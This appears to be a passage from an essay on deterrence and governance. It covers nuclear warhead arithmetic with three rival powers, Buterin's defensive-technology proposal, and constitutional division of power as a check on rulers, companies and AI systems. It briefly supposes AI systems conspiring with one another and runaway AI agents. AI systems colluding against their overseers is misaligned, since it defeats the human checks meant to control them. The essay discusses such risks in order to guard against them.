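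Nuclear planners are already dealing with a shift from two major nuclear powers to three. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a stable order led by the United States and Russia giving way to a more volatile one as China builds up its arsenal. In October 2023 a commission appointed by Congress concluded that American forces must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that existing plans to modernise those forces would not be enough.

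A retaliatory force that can deter either Russia or China may not be able to deter both at once. Suppose American planners want 400 warheads to survive an attack and deter Russia, and expect half of their warheads to survive. They would need 800. If they also want 400 left to deter China after a war with Russia, they would need 1,600, which is more than the 1,550 that New START allowed. Planners who aim at the other side's weapons need even more. China has built about 320 new missile silos, and aiming two warheads at each would use 640.

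Russia would see any extra American warheads as a threat, whatever their purpose, and might add its own. A similar chain already runs through Asia, where India arms against China and Pakistan arms against India. Planners can break the chain by settling for fewer warheads. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, argued that the United States did not need to outnumber its rivals' combined forces to deter them. He was right if a modest number of surviving warheads is enough to deter, as Brodie thought, but each additional rival makes it harder to persuade a government of this.

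### Defence and divided power

In his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as air filtering, early detection of disease, better vaccines and more secure software. He thought that easily defended places, such as mountainous Switzerland, have tended to be freer because their people need not submit to a strong protector.

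Defence requires none of the four conditions. It doesn't depend on finding the attacker or frightening someone who wants to die. Suppose someone releases a disease that each patient passes on to three others. One case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If clean air and vaccines cut the number each patient infects to an average of 0.9, the outbreak dies out, whether it was started by a foreign government, a cult or a laboratory worker who made a mistake.

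Buterin's approach therefore works against small groups, martyrs, anonymous attackers and runaway AI agents, while retaliation mostly does not. For software, his approach requires speed. HeadTopics quotes Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, as saying that the time between the detection of a security flaw and its exploitation has fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for more than 30 hours.

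Defence can also weaken deterrence between governments. A government that avoids using biological weapons for fear of infecting its own people would lose that fear if it secretly vaccinated them. Sharing vaccines widely would avoid this problem, but rivals are unlikely to share a good missile shield. Defence might also be insufficient if superintelligence arrived quickly. Buterin accepted this in a follow-up essay in January 2025 and proposed that governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

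Technical safeguards don't constrain a ruler who controls the people who build them. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney revived an older republican tradition whose thinkers equally feared violence between rivals with no government above them and violence by a government that nobody can restrain. They wanted to divide power so that each part could check the others. In a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly*, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to controlling superintelligence.

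Constitutional restraints can limit a ruler who no longer needs his population, because they apply before he has an army that obeys only him. They can also limit a company, through outside inspectors and courts, and an AI system that a government runs. Goldstein makes a related suggestion, that developers build AIs in very different ways to make it harder for the AIs to conspire. It draws on Schelling's observation that a mob of twenty will not overpower a man with six bullets if its members cannot coordinate. Constitutional restraints do little against a lone poisoner or a foreign state, which never agreed to them.

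The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president cannot maintain an army without Congress's renewed consent. Human soldiers have also checked leaders' power by refusing orders. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Robots would not refuse unless someone had designed them to. A constitution for an automated army would have to include a way to block such orders, for example by requiring the legislature and the courts to unlock the machines with their own keys before any could fire on citizens.
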